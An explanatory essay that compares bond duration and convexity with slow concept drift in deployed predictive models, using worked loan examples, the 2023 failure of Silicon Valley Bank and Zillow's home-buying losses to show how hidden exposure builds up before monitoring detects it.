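# Latent duration risk: how slow environmental shifts break deployed AI systems

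## Duration in finance and drift in machine learning

Latent duration risk is the danger that a deployed AI system keeps looking sound while a slow change in its surroundings makes its predictions worse. The word "duration" comes from bond finance, where it measures how much value a bond loses when interest rates rise. A bank that owns long-dated bonds can report steady income for years while higher rates wipe out much of the bonds' value. A model fitted to data from one period and still used in the next can carry a similar exposure. "Latent duration risk" is not an established term in machine learning, where researchers study the underlying problem as concept drift and dataset shift.

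### Why a bond loses value when yields rise

A bond pays fixed interest (the coupon) every year or half-year and repays the principal at maturity. These payments stay the same when market interest rates change, so the bond's price has to adjust. *Interest Rate Risk*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a $1,000 Treasury bond with a 3% coupon and ten years to maturity. A year later, new bonds pay 4%, so the old bond's price falls to $925. A buyer who pays $925 and holds the bond for its remaining nine years earns an annual return, or yield, of 4%, the same as on a new bond.

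This follows from discounting. If the yield is y, a payment of $1 due in t years is worth 1/(1 + y)^t dollars today. A higher y reduces the present value of every payment, and distant payments lose proportionally more because the discount compounds annually.

Duration sums this up in one number. The FDIC's *Sensitivity to Market Risk* (2024), a chapter of the manual for examiners at the US deposit insurer, works it out for a three-year bond with a 5% coupon at a yield of 10%. The payments of $50, $50 and $1,050 have present values of $45.5, $41.3 and $788.9, which add up to a price of about $875.7. Weighting each payment's waiting time by its share of the price gives an average wait of 2.85 years. Dividing by 1.10, which is one plus the yield, gives 2.59. If yields rise by one percentage point, the bond loses roughly 2.59% of its value. (Textbooks call the average wait "Macaulay duration"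 and the percentage figure "modified duration". Plain "duration" usually means the percentage.)

Duration is a straight-line estimate, and the true relation between price and yield is a curve. Convexity corrects for the bend, by measuring how the sensitivity itself changes as yields move:

proportional price change ≈ −D·Δy + ½·C·(Δy)²

D is the duration, C is the convexity, and Δy is the change in yield as a decimal (0.01 for one percentage point). For example, two bonds each pay a 2% annual coupon and trade at face value because the yield is also 2%. One matures in two years and the other in twenty.

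| | Two-year bond | Twenty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (D) | 1.94 | 16.35 |
| Convexity (C) | 5.7 | 315.6 |
| Yield rises to 3%: formula | −1.9% | −14.8% |
| Yield rises to 3%: exact repricing | −1.9% | −14.9% |
| Yield rises to 5%: duration term alone | −5.8% | −49.1% |
| Yield rises to 5%: full formula | −5.6% | −34.9% |
| Yield rises to 5%: exact repricing | −5.6% | −37.4% |

Convexity hardly matters for the two-year bond, but it matters a great deal for the twenty-year bond under a three-point rise. Even the full formula slightly understates the loss in that case, because it leaves out the higher-order terms.

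In this example convexity works in the owner's favour, as it always does for a fixed-rate bond without embedded options, according to the CFA Institute's *Yield-Based Bond Convexity and Portfolio Properties*. Mortgages are different because homeowners refinance when rates fall and stay put when rates rise, so the loans last longer just when the lender would like the money back. The FDIC describes the result as negative convexity, meaning that duration lengthens as rates rise and losses accelerate. The CFA Institute also notes that a lower coupon or a lower yield means a higher duration, other things being equal, so a bank that buys long bonds when rates are very low takes on the most sensitivity to rate changes.

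### Two measures of a bank's exposure

FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, notes that a bond's market price matters little to an investor who holds it to maturity. A bank is in a weaker position because much of its funding can be withdrawn. The Basel Committee's *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2026), part of the international standards for bank supervisors, treats the mismatch between long-maturity assets and short-maturity liabilities as a normal feature of banking.

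Suppose a simple bank owns $100 of the twenty-year bonds above. It bought them with $90 from depositors, who earn 0.5% interest, and $10 from shareholders. We can use two numbers to describe how the bank is doing.

Net interest income is the interest the bank earns minus the interest it pays. Here it is $2.00 minus $0.45, or $1.55 a year. Banks project this figure over a short horizon, typically one to three years according to the Basel Committee's *Application guidance on interest rate risk in the banking book* (2026).

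Economic value of equity is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, counting cash flows until the last position has run off. A real bank also includes off-balance-sheet items. For this bank, economic value of equity starts at $10.

Now yields rise by one point, to 3%, and the bank lifts its deposit rate to 1%. Net interest income falls to $1.10, which is still a profit. But the bonds are worth only $85.1 against $90 of deposits, so the economic value of equity is about −$4.9. If competition later forces the bank to pay depositors the full 3%, it will lose $0.70 a year. That damage shows up in the economic value of equity at once, but in net interest income only as deposit rates catch up.

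The −$4.9 figure is based on valuing the deposits, which are a debt, at their full face value. If depositors leave their money at 1% for many years, the bank has cheap funding and is better off than the figure suggests. The FDIC manual warns that deposits without a fixed term make economic value hard to estimate for this reason. The bank's accounts may still show none of this. The Basel Committee notes that changes in market rates have no significant effect on the book value of existing holdings under amortised cost, an accounting method that starts from what the bank originally paid. The bonds therefore stay on the books at about $100.

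The Basel Committee observes that most commercial banks manage rate risk mainly by earnings measures, while regulators tend to prefer economic value as a benchmark. The Risk.net article *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* recounts from the Federal Reserve's review that Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, watched income and ignored economic value. A preference for earnings can reflect a real trade-off, because no bank can remove the risks to income and economic value at the same time. In the Basel guidance's example, a bank with $100 of capital to invest can buy a long-dated government bond, which locks in a stable income but leaves the value exposed to rates, or lend overnight, which keeps the value stable but makes the income swing.

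### What a trained model takes for granted

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Engineers collect past examples, each pairing inputs X with an outcome Y, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's output fits the outcomes well. After testing the model on examples not used in training, the organisation deploys it. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a paper on drift detection, states that this routine assumes the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment. A good test score can't confirm that the process will stay constant. If the test cases come from the same years as the training cases, the score shows only that the model works for those years. Webb, Hyde and colleagues write in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) that most machine learning systems embody "the world as it was when the model was formed".

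As an example of what can change, suppose a loan-scoring model has one input, whether an applicant's debts are low or high relative to income. In the training data, 80% of borrowers have low debts, and 10% of those default. The other 20% have high debts, and 30% of those default. The overall default rate is 14%, and the model predicts a 10% chance of default for a low-debt borrower and 30% for a high-debt one.

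Some years later the overall default rate is 20%, which could have happened in at least two ways. The lender may have attracted more indebted customers, so that half now have high debts, while each group still defaults at the same rate as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), does not. The model's probabilities remain correct for both groups, and its average prediction rises to 20% along with the default rate.

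Alternatively, the mix of customers may have stayed the same while higher interest rates made repayment harder for everyone, so that 16% of low-debt borrowers and 36% of high-debt borrowers now default. This is concept drift, a change in P(Y|X). Because the applications look the same as before, the average prediction stays at 14%, even though one borrower in five now defaults.

In the concept-drift case, the model has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should default, but now 16% do. The ranking still holds, since high-debt borrowers are still the riskier group. This makes the damage easy to miss, because AUROC, a very common score for such models, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.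 A lender that uses the model only to pick the safer applicants may notice little, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities will undercharge everybody.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real loans in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained models on 134,804 loans that the US platform LendingClub made in 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. The models' ranking of loans by risk held up, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. Shifting every prediction by the same constant on the log-odds scale, so that the average matched the 2016 default rate, removed most of the mismatch. A lender couldn't have done this at the time, since it requires knowing how the 2016 loans turned out. Shoeibi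 and colleagues say that the public data do not identify a cause, so it is unclear whether concept drift was responsible. When they artificially changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, their checks responded only to the larger changes, so the checks could have missed weaker drift.

In the invented example, the cause is a background variable, the interest rate, which barely moved during the training years, so the program could not learn its effect. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of model monitoring, trace the difficulty of detecting concept drift to this kind of hidden variable. They add that concept drift usually degrades performance, whereas a shift in the inputs may be harmless.

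A model may become less accurate when its inputs change, even if P(Y|X) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial drifting data, mentions a model trained only on data from sunny days, with no cars in rain or snow. A car in the rain is still a car, so P(Y|X) hasn't changed, but the model is now being used on inputs for which nobody has checked it.

Terminology varies between papers. Many authors call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift", while Webb and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift. Using "concept drift" only for changes in P(Y|X) avoids much confusion.

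### Sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift

The timing of a change matters as much as its kind. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, distinguish four patterns:

- **Sudden drift:** one state of the world replaces another at once, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one that reads differently.
- **Incremental drift:** the world passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out.
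- **Gradual drift:** the old state and the new one alternate for a while. A reader of property news moves from dwelling houses to holiday homes but keeps going back to the old interest.
- **Recurring drift:** an earlier state returns, as in fashion.

A one-off outlier doesn't count as drift, and no model should adapt to it.

"Gradual drift" is a poor name for alternation between two processes, and writers use it loosely. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives long economic cycles as its example of gradual drift, though an economy seldom alternates between two fixed states. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual from incremental drift more clearly. In incremental drift, the parameters of the process that generates the data change a little at every step, whereas in gradual drift two processes coexist and each new observation comes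 from one or the other.

Slow drift is a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) that is small in each monitoring period but large in total. Incremental drift is the central case. If the default rate of low-debt borrowers rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month, no single month looks unusual, but after five years the rate has gone from 10% to 16%. Gradual drift also counts if the old and new patterns coexist for many monitoring periods. Recurring drift counts when its cycle is longer than the period covered by the training data. An interest-rate cycle can be that long, whereas a few years of data already include the seasonal cycle. Sudden drift does not count as slow drift, however much damage it does.

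Webb and colleagues define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the distributions at its start and end. In their terms, slow drift has a low rate and a large magnitude. (Their "drift duration" is the time a drift takes and is unrelated to bond duration.) Researchers give incremental drift less attention than its importance here justifies. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that the intermediate steps of incremental drift may not be statistically significant, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) acknowledges that incremental drift is relevant but concentrates on abrupt and gradual drift.

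### What the bank and the model have in common

The bank bought its bonds when yields were 2%, and the lender trained its model when defaults ran at 14%. A regime is a period in which the background variables and the relations among them stay roughly stable. Both institutions kept a position that suited one regime after conditions had shifted to a regime it did not suit. Meanwhile, the bonds still paid their coupons and the model still returned a probability for every applicant.

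The term "duration" applies to a model only by analogy. A buyer can calculate a bond's duration from its payment schedule on the day of purchase. A model has no such schedule, so its owner has to estimate its sensitivity to interest rates or any other background variable, often from training data in which that variable hardly changed.

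## Silicon Valley Bank: how a rate exposure built up and came due

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for start-up companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed on 10 March 2023 after a two-day run. It had put a large share of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds when interest rates were very low. As rates rose during 2022, the bonds lost value almost equal to the bank's equity, yet its interest income grew and its credit ratings did not change.

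### Where the money came from and where it went

SVB's typical client was a technology or life-science company that deposited a large sum from venture capital investors and spent it over the next few years. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* links the bank's growth directly to this cycle. Investors funded these companies heavily in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were exceptionally low. SVB's deposits rose from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Federal Reserve reports that the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021.

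Companies that have just raised cash have little need to borrow, so SVB could not lend the money out as fast as it arrived. Instead, it bought securities, mainly mortgage-backed securities from US government agencies, which pass on the payments from a pool of home loans. The agencies' backing makes default a minor worry, but long-term, fixed-rate securities are still exposed to changes in interest rates, and most of SVB's had ten years or more left to run. At the end of 2022, securities made up 55% of the group's assets, compared with 25% at other large banks.

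The boom enlarged a position SVB already held. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) traces it back more than a decade. In 2012 the bank had only $22.8 billion in assets, but 55% of them were already securities, and $13.9 billion of its funding came from deposits that paid no interest. Paying depositors nothing while earning the yield on long bonds was very profitable as long as rates stayed low.

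SVB classed 78% of its securities as "held to maturity", a label for bonds that a bank intends and is able to keep until they mature. These bonds stay on the books at amortised cost, so a fall in their market price doesn't change the balance sheet. The other bonds were "available for sale" and appeared at market value. If a bank sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds, it generally has to revalue all the rest at market prices.

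### The arithmetic of the loss

The percentages above give the size of the held-to-maturity portfolio:

$212 billion × 0.55 × 0.78 ≈ $91 billion

According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the unrealised loss on this portfolio (the gap between its book value and its market value) rose from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion during 2022. The year-end loss was about 16.7% of the portfolio's $91 billion. The portfolio had a duration of 6.2 at the end of the year, so the rule of thumb implies that yields had risen by about 2.7 percentage points (16.7 ÷ 6.2).

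That estimate is probably too low, because the duration was only 4.1 years at the end of 2021 and grew by half as rates rose. Dividing the loss by 4.1 gives an implied rate rise of 4.1 points. Dividing it by the midpoint duration, 5.15, gives about 3.2 points, which is likely to be more accurate. If the duration had stayed at 4.1 years, a rise of 3.2 points would have cost SVB around $12 billion instead of $15.2 billion.

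An ordinary bond's duration shrinks a little when yields rise, because heavier discounting reduces the value of distant payments most. Mortgage securities have negative convexity, so their duration lengthens instead. Few homeowners refinance a low-rate loan once rates have risen, so repayments arrive later than the bank expected. SVB's mix of held-to-maturity securities changed little during 2022, when the bank bought about $5 billion and received $11.5 billion in repayments, so slower prepayment probably explains most of the lengthening. A risk manager who forecast interest rates perfectly but relied on the duration from the end of 2021 would still have underestimated the loss.

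The bank reported equity of $15.5 billion at the end of 2022. Subtracting the held-to-maturity loss leaves $0.3 billion, before any tax relief, to support $209 billion of assets. (The available-for-sale bonds had lost another $2.5 billion, but the equity figure already reflected that, since those bonds were on the books at market value.)

This sum revalues only the bonds. The Stanford economist Amit Seru has done a rough calculation for the entire balance sheet. He assumes $200 billion of assets with an average duration of 3.8, which lose $22.8 billion when rates rise three points. He also assumes $185 billion of liabilities with a duration of only 0.2. Their value falls by about $1.8 billion when the relevant rates rise 4.8 points, which reduces the net loss to $21 billion. SVB had $15 billion of equity in this simplified version, so its economic value of equity was about −$6 billion.

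The result depends heavily on the assumed liability duration of 0.2, which implies that SVB would soon have to pay market rates on almost all its deposits. With a duration of 0.9, the gain on the liabilities would have been about $8 billion and the economic value of equity would have been just above zero. Nobody could look up the correct duration, because it depended on how long depositors would accept low interest.

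### What the usual indicators showed

SVB's parent group had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 10% for large banks. This ratio is a bank's core shareholder capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The weights mainly reflect the chance of default, so agency-backed bonds count for little, whatever their maturity. The held-to-maturity loss did not reduce the capital either. Rosengren and Comati point out that the rules that then applied to SVB did not even require it to recognise losses on its available-for-sale bonds in regulatory capital.

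SVB looked weaker on a plain ratio of equity to total assets. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) puts it at the 10th percentile of US banks on this measure before rates rose, so about nine in ten banks were better capitalised.

SVB's income looked healthy for longer, with net interest income rising 41% in 2022 to $4.5 billion. Higher rates and a larger portfolio raised what the bank earned, while it paid an average of only 0.46% on deposits. In the first half of the year, SVB expected rising rates to increase net interest income further. But in October, according to the Federal Reserve, management told supervisors that it expected net interest income to fall in the fourth quarter.

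SVB's long-term measures of rate exposure had been a concern since 2017, when they first breached the bank's own limits. SVB later addressed the problem partly by changing its modelling assumptions. It had published one such measure, the sensitivity of its economic value of equity, every quarter, but *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* notes that it left the figures out of its annual filing for 2022.

The two measures diverged because a rate loss lowers net interest income only as the bank pays more interest on deposits, and in 2022 many depositors still accepted very low rates. Spread over roughly six years, the $15.2 billion loss comes to about $2.5 billion a year, which is roughly how much less the old bonds would earn than new ones bought at current yields. That annual shortfall is more than half of SVB's net interest income for 2022.

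Outside observers were mostly calm. The rating agencies kept the bank's ratings stable from 2015 until March 2023, and on 1 March 2023 12 equity analysts rated the shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell". Rosengren and Comati find that statistical models of default risk also reacted late, because they rely on book values. Some investors were more sceptical. The share price fell from November 2021, and short sellers increased their bets against the bank from April 2022.

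They needed no inside information. *Liquidity vs solvency in bank runs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites page 95 of the group's annual report for stockholders' equity of $16.3 billion and the notes on page 125 for the $15.2 billion loss. The exposure was latent because the headline figures left it out, but a reader could have found it by comparing the two pages.

### From a slow loss to a sudden failure

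Higher rates also hurt SVB through its clients. Venture capital investment fell sharply in the second half of 2022, so start-ups raised less money but kept spending what they had. Kelly and Rose (2025), in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, calculate that by 8 March 2023, before the run began, SVB had lost 17.5% of its deposits in under a year. Deposits across the banking system had fallen by 3.1% from their peak in April 2022.

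SVB needed cash, but it couldn't sell held-to-maturity bonds without bringing the $15.2 billion loss onto its balance sheet. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale securities instead, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and that it planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Within half an hour Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announced that it was closing down. Moody's cut SVB's credit rating the same night.

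US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94% of SVB's deposits by value were uninsured. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's remaining $166 billion in deposits. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion, bringing the two-day total to about 85% of deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed.

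Jiang and colleagues offer a model of how a gradual loss can produce such an abrupt end. It starts from the idea that deposits are worth something to a bank while depositors accept less than the market rate. Economists call this value the deposit franchise. In simplified form, the bank is solvent if

E − L + f·N ≥ 0

E is the bank's book equity and L is the fall in the market value of its assets. N is the amount of deposits that stay, and f is the value to the bank of each dollar that stays. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets at book value, $8 of equity and $92 of deposits, and f is five cents. The table shows the left-hand side of the formula in three cases.

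| | Everyone stays | All uninsured depositors leave |
|---|---|---|
| Asset loss $2, uninsured deposits $80 | $10.6 | $6.6 |
| Asset loss $10, uninsured deposits $80 | $2.6 | −$1.4 |
| Asset loss $10, uninsured deposits $20 | $2.6 | $1.6 |

With a small loss, the bank survives even if every uninsured depositor leaves, so nobody has a reason to rush. With a loss of $10 and $80 of uninsured deposits, the outcome depends on what depositors expect of one another. Staying is sensible if they all stay, because the bank remains solvent, but if they withdraw more than $52, the bank becomes insolvent and those who left first were right. Jiang and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling solvency run. It can happen even if the bank can sell every asset at its full market price, because the bank loses franchise value when depositors leave.

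The example keeps f fixed for simplicity. In practice, the franchise can become more valuable as rates rise, because the gap between market rates and what the bank pays depositors widens. This offsets part of the loss on long bonds, but a bank that relies on it as a hedge loses that hedge in a run.

### The dispute over the cause

Rosengren and Comati blame the position itself, which they say left SVB at risk from a sharp rise in rates for well over a decade before that rise came in 2022. In *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023*, Metrick (2024) writes that the failure drew attention to significant weaknesses across the banking system, and that a panic then spread to other vulnerable banks. He considers the case ideal for teaching the basic economics of banking, an idea reflected in the title of the American Economic Association's interview with him, *A textbook bank run*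 (2024).

Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the depositors. They used market prices to estimate what US banks' assets were worth in March 2023 and found an average decline of 10%, or about $2.2 trillion in total. SVB's loss was not extreme, since about 500 banks had larger ones, but only 1% of banks relied more on uninsured funding. Uninsured deposits financed 78% of SVB's assets, compared with 23% at the average bank.

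The estimated loss is sensitive to how quickly borrowers repay their mortgages. Assuming earlier repayment reduces it, but it still exceeds $1 trillion, and the ranking of banks by fragility hardly changes. More importantly, the model identifies banks where a run is possible but cannot estimate how likely one is. Few of the banks it flags have failed. Government intervention may be the reason, but it also makes the model hard to test.

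Kelly and Rose think that both bond losses and uninsured deposits explain too little. Losses had been high for several quarters and were already shrinking by March 2023, so they do not account for the timing. Nor do the two measures pick out the right banks. Kelly and Rose compare the six that suffered most:

| Bank | Uninsured share of deposits | Unrealised losses as a share of equity | Outcome in 2023 |
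|---|---|---|---|
| Silvergate | 89% | 32% | closed itself in March |
| SVB | 94% | 87% | failed in March |
| Signature | 89% | 27% | failed in March |
| First Republic | 67% | 154% | failed in May |
| PacWest | 50% | 49% | narrowly escaped failure |
| Western Alliance | 54% | 75% | narrowly escaped failure |
| Industry (approximate) | 45% | 65% | |

Signature failed although its losses on loans and securities, relative to equity, were less than half the industry average. Amalgamated Bank had no run, although its losses by the same measure equaled its entire equity and 62% of its deposits were uninsured. Even after the authorities moved SVB's deposits to a new, fully insured bank, withdrawals continued until the end of that week.

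Kelly and Rose therefore blame the banks' business models. All six focused on venture capital or cryptocurrency, two sectors that shrank in 2022, and by March 2023 investors had concluded that such banks were no longer viable.

Kelly and Rose's argument is persuasive for Signature and Silvergate but less so for SVB, where they accept that the standard account fits best. If SVB's bonds had kept their value, it could have sold them near cost and paid the depositors who were leaving. If most of its deposits had been insured, it could probably have carried on for years with poor earnings, as hundreds of banks with larger losses did. SVB's failure therefore probably required both the rate exposure, which made the bank fragile over many years, and the uninsured deposits, which determined how quickly it fell.

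The business-model explanation also involves interest rates. The rise in rates that lowered the price of SVB's bonds helped reduce the venture funding that supplied its deposits. An estimate based on the bonds' duration alone would have left out this second effect, which forced the bank to sell bonds when prices were low.

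## How a deployed model builds up hidden exposure

A bank like SVB takes on its exposure when it buys bonds. An organisation that uses a predictive model takes on exposure with every decision it bases on the model's output, such as a loan, an insurance policy or a house purchase. Four factors determine how large the hidden loss can become:

- **Sensitivity:** how much the model's error grows when a background variable, such as the interest rate, changes by one unit.
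- **Movement:** how far the background variable moves from its level in the training data.
- **Binding time:** how long each decision commits the organisation. An email provider can release a wrongly blocked message in seconds, but a lender that has fixed the rate on a thirty-year mortgage may have to live with it for decades.
- **Label delay:** the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known.

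Sensitivity and movement determine how wrong each new decision is. Binding time and label delay determine how many wrong decisions pile up before anyone can stop or reverse them. Long binding times often come with long label delays, but not always. A bank may realise within weeks that it has priced its mortgages too low but be unable to change them. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic model at any time but may wait years to learn whether its predictions were right.

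### A sensitivity formula for models

Let z be a background variable and z₀ its value in the training period. R(z) is the expected loss per decision if the organisation keeps using the same model when the variable stands at z. For a change of Δz = z − z₀,

R(z) ≈ R(z₀) + R′(z₀)Δz + ½R″(z₀)(Δz)²

R′(z₀) is the extra loss per unit of change at the starting point, and R″(z₀) is the rate at which that sensitivity itself changes. The formula has the same form as the one for bonds:

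| | Bond | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment | Yield, Δy | Background variable, Δz |
| Quantity affected | Price, as a proportion of the starting price | Expected loss per decision |
| First-order sensitivity | −D (duration) | R′(z₀) |
| Second-order correction | C (convexity) | R″(z₀) |

Positive convexity protects a bond's owner, but a positive R″ means that the model's losses accelerate, as SVB's losses on its mortgage securities did. The signs have opposite meanings because the bond formula tracks value and the model formula tracks loss.

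Suppose a lender sets its prices to cover a default rate of 8% and loses 60 cents on each dollar that defaults. If each one-point rise in interest rates adds two points to the default rate, the lender loses an extra $1.20 per $100 lent for each one-point rise, so R′ is 1.20. A three-point rise costs $3.60. If borrowers also run out of savings as rates climb, each further point adds a larger loss than the last. An R″ of 0.40 would add ½ × 0.40 × 3² = $1.80, for a total of $5.40.

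The size of R′ depends on how the organisation measures loss. Data scientists often score predicted probabilities by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Miscalibration adds the square of the gap between the predicted and true default rates to this score. In the example, the gap is 0.02Δz, so the penalty is 0.0004(Δz)². Its slope at z₀ is zero, so by this measure all of the exposure is in the second-order term. An engineer who tested the model against a very small change in rates would find almost no harm, yet a three-point rise does nine times as much damage as a one-point rise.

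### Why the training data leave the sensitivity unmeasured

An organisation can estimate R′ only by comparing periods in which the background variable differed. If the variable barely changed, the comparison provides very little information about R′.

A standard result for fitting a straight line shows how little. The uncertainty (standard error) of the estimated slope is roughly

σ / (√n × s)

Here n is the number of periods, s is the standard deviation of the background variable, and σ is the variation in the outcome from other causes. Suppose a lender has 36 months of data, and its monthly default rate varies by about 0.5 points for reasons unrelated to interest rates. If interest rates had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the standard error is 0.5 / (6 × 0.1), or 0.83. If the true effect is two points of default per point of interest, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between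 0.3 and 3.7. If rates had varied ten times as much, the range would be about 1.8 to 2.2.

Adding more loans helps little, because all loans made in the same month face the same interest rate. A million loans over three years provide only 36 observations of the rate. If the rate never moved, s is zero, and the training program could give the interest rate any weight without changing how well the model fits. An organisation can look for evidence of the rate's effect in longer histories or other markets, which is part of stress testing.

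### The Lucas critique

Even a precise estimate of R′ may no longer hold after a change of regime. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised using statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that people act partly on what they expect policymakers to do, so a new policy changes their behaviour and with it the relations economists had estimated under the old one.

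One of his examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation tended to accompany lower unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this by keeping inflation permanently high, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would fade.

The same reasoning applies to the lender. Suppose the central bank always reversed its rate rises within a few months during the training years. Borrowers could get through a rise by drawing on savings, and the lender would correctly estimate that rates had a small effect on defaults. If the central bank then keeps rates high for years, a one-point rise will cause many more defaults than it did before. More data from the training years would only make the lender more confident in an estimate that no longer holds.

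Deploying a model can itself be a policy change that alters how people behave. If a lender starts to reward low credit-card balances, some applicants will pay off their cards just before applying, and a low balance will no longer indicate as much caution as it did in the training data.

Lucas's argument shows that a relation may break under a new policy, but not whether it will or by how much. Some relations are more likely to hold than others. A rate rise increases the monthly payment on a floating-rate loan by a calculable amount, whatever the borrower expects. How the borrower will respond is much less certain.

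### A loan example with late outcomes

Label delay can let a small drift grow large before anyone sees it. Suppose a model predicts that 8% of a lender's new customers will default. This is correct for loans made in month 0, but the true rate rises by 0.16 percentage points with each monthly cohort. The lender learns each cohort's outcome after 12 months and has an alarm that sounds when the error reaches one percentage point.

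| Month | True default rate of new loans | Error on new loans | Newest cohort with a known outcome | Error the lender can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00% | 0.00 | none | none |
| 7 | 9.12% | 1.12 | none | none |
| 12 | 9.92% | 1.92 | month 0 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 10.88% | 2.88 | month 6 | 0.96 |
| 19 | 11.04% | 3.04 | month 7 | 1.12 |

The error on new loans passes one point in month 7, but the alarm sounds only in month 19, when the error is already 3.04 points. The lender's first evidence, in month 12, is especially misleading because it shows a perfectly calibrated model when the error on new loans is almost two points.

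If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, it has made 20,000 by the end of month 19, and 304 more of them will default than the model predicted. About 45 of these extra defaults have shown up in the reports, and the other 259 are latent exposure.

When the alarm sounds, the error on new loans is roughly the alarm threshold plus the speed of the drift times the label delay. Here that is 1 + 0.16 × 12 = 2.92 points, which rises to 3.04 because the alarm has to wait for a whole monthly cohort to cross the threshold. Cutting the threshold to half a point would bring the alarm forward to month 16, with an error of 2.56 points, while cutting the label delay to six months would bring it forward to month 13, with an error of 2.08 points. In this example, the lender gains more from learning outcomes sooner than from a more sensitive alarm.

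The example assumes that a cohort's defaults depend only on its month of origination, but a worsening economy also hurts people who borrowed earlier. If each cohort's default rate instead reflects average conditions over its 12 months, and conditions worsen at the same pace as before, the alarm sounds in month 13 because the problem shows up sooner in older loans. But predictions for new loans at that point are again off by 3.04 points, because the loans that trigger the alarm are 12 months older than the newest ones. The lender also loses more on its existing loans.

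*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time before an outcome arrives the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Regulated firms face a further delay because they must check and approve a new model before using it. If our lender needs six months for this, it will be lending with a four-point error by month 25. Watching the applications in the meantime would not reveal this drift, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

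### Many decisions, one error

A lender normally relies on the law of large numbers. If 10,000 borrowers each have an 8% chance of default and their defaults are independent, about 800 will default, with a standard deviation of 27. Some borrowers lose a job while others get a raise, and most of these differences cancel out.

An error in the model affects every loan in the same direction, so it does not cancel out across loans. At the true rate of 11.04%, the lender should expect 1,104 defaults, which is 304 more than predicted, or about 11 standard deviations. Lending to more people would increase the loss without making it less certain. A hundred loan officers with different habits would make some mistakes that offset one another, although they too might all assume that interest rates will stay low.

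Separate models can fail together for the same reason. A bank may use one model to approve loans, another to set credit limits and a third to estimate how much to hold in reserve. If engineers fitted all three to the same low-rate years, a rise in rates will make the bank approve too many loans, set limits too high and hold too little in reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, tells banks to assess this aggregate risk as well as each model's own risk. It lists shared assumptions, data and methods as sources of aggregate risk. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

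### Zillow's home-buying business

The US property website Zillow spent about three and a half years buying homes directly from their owners and reselling them. Such firms, known as iBuyers, use an automated valuation model to make a cash offer within hours. After buying a house, the firm owns it until it finds another buyer, even if the forecast behind the offer turns out to be wrong.

iBuyers have short binding times compared with bonds. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examined iBuyers' transactions in five US markets from 2013 to 2018. The firms held a house for a median of about 100 days and sold roughly three-quarters within six months. But their gross margin was only about 5%, so a fairly small forecasting error could wipe it out.

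On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had aimed to keep its result per home within two percentage points of break-even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021. In the fourth quarter it lost 6.19%, according to its February 2022 shareholder letter.

In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It ended the quarter with about 10,000 homes, worth some $4 billion at roughly $400,000 each, so an error of one percentage point in forecasting prices across the whole market would have cost about $40 million. When it announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, equivalent to an error of more than seven percentage points.

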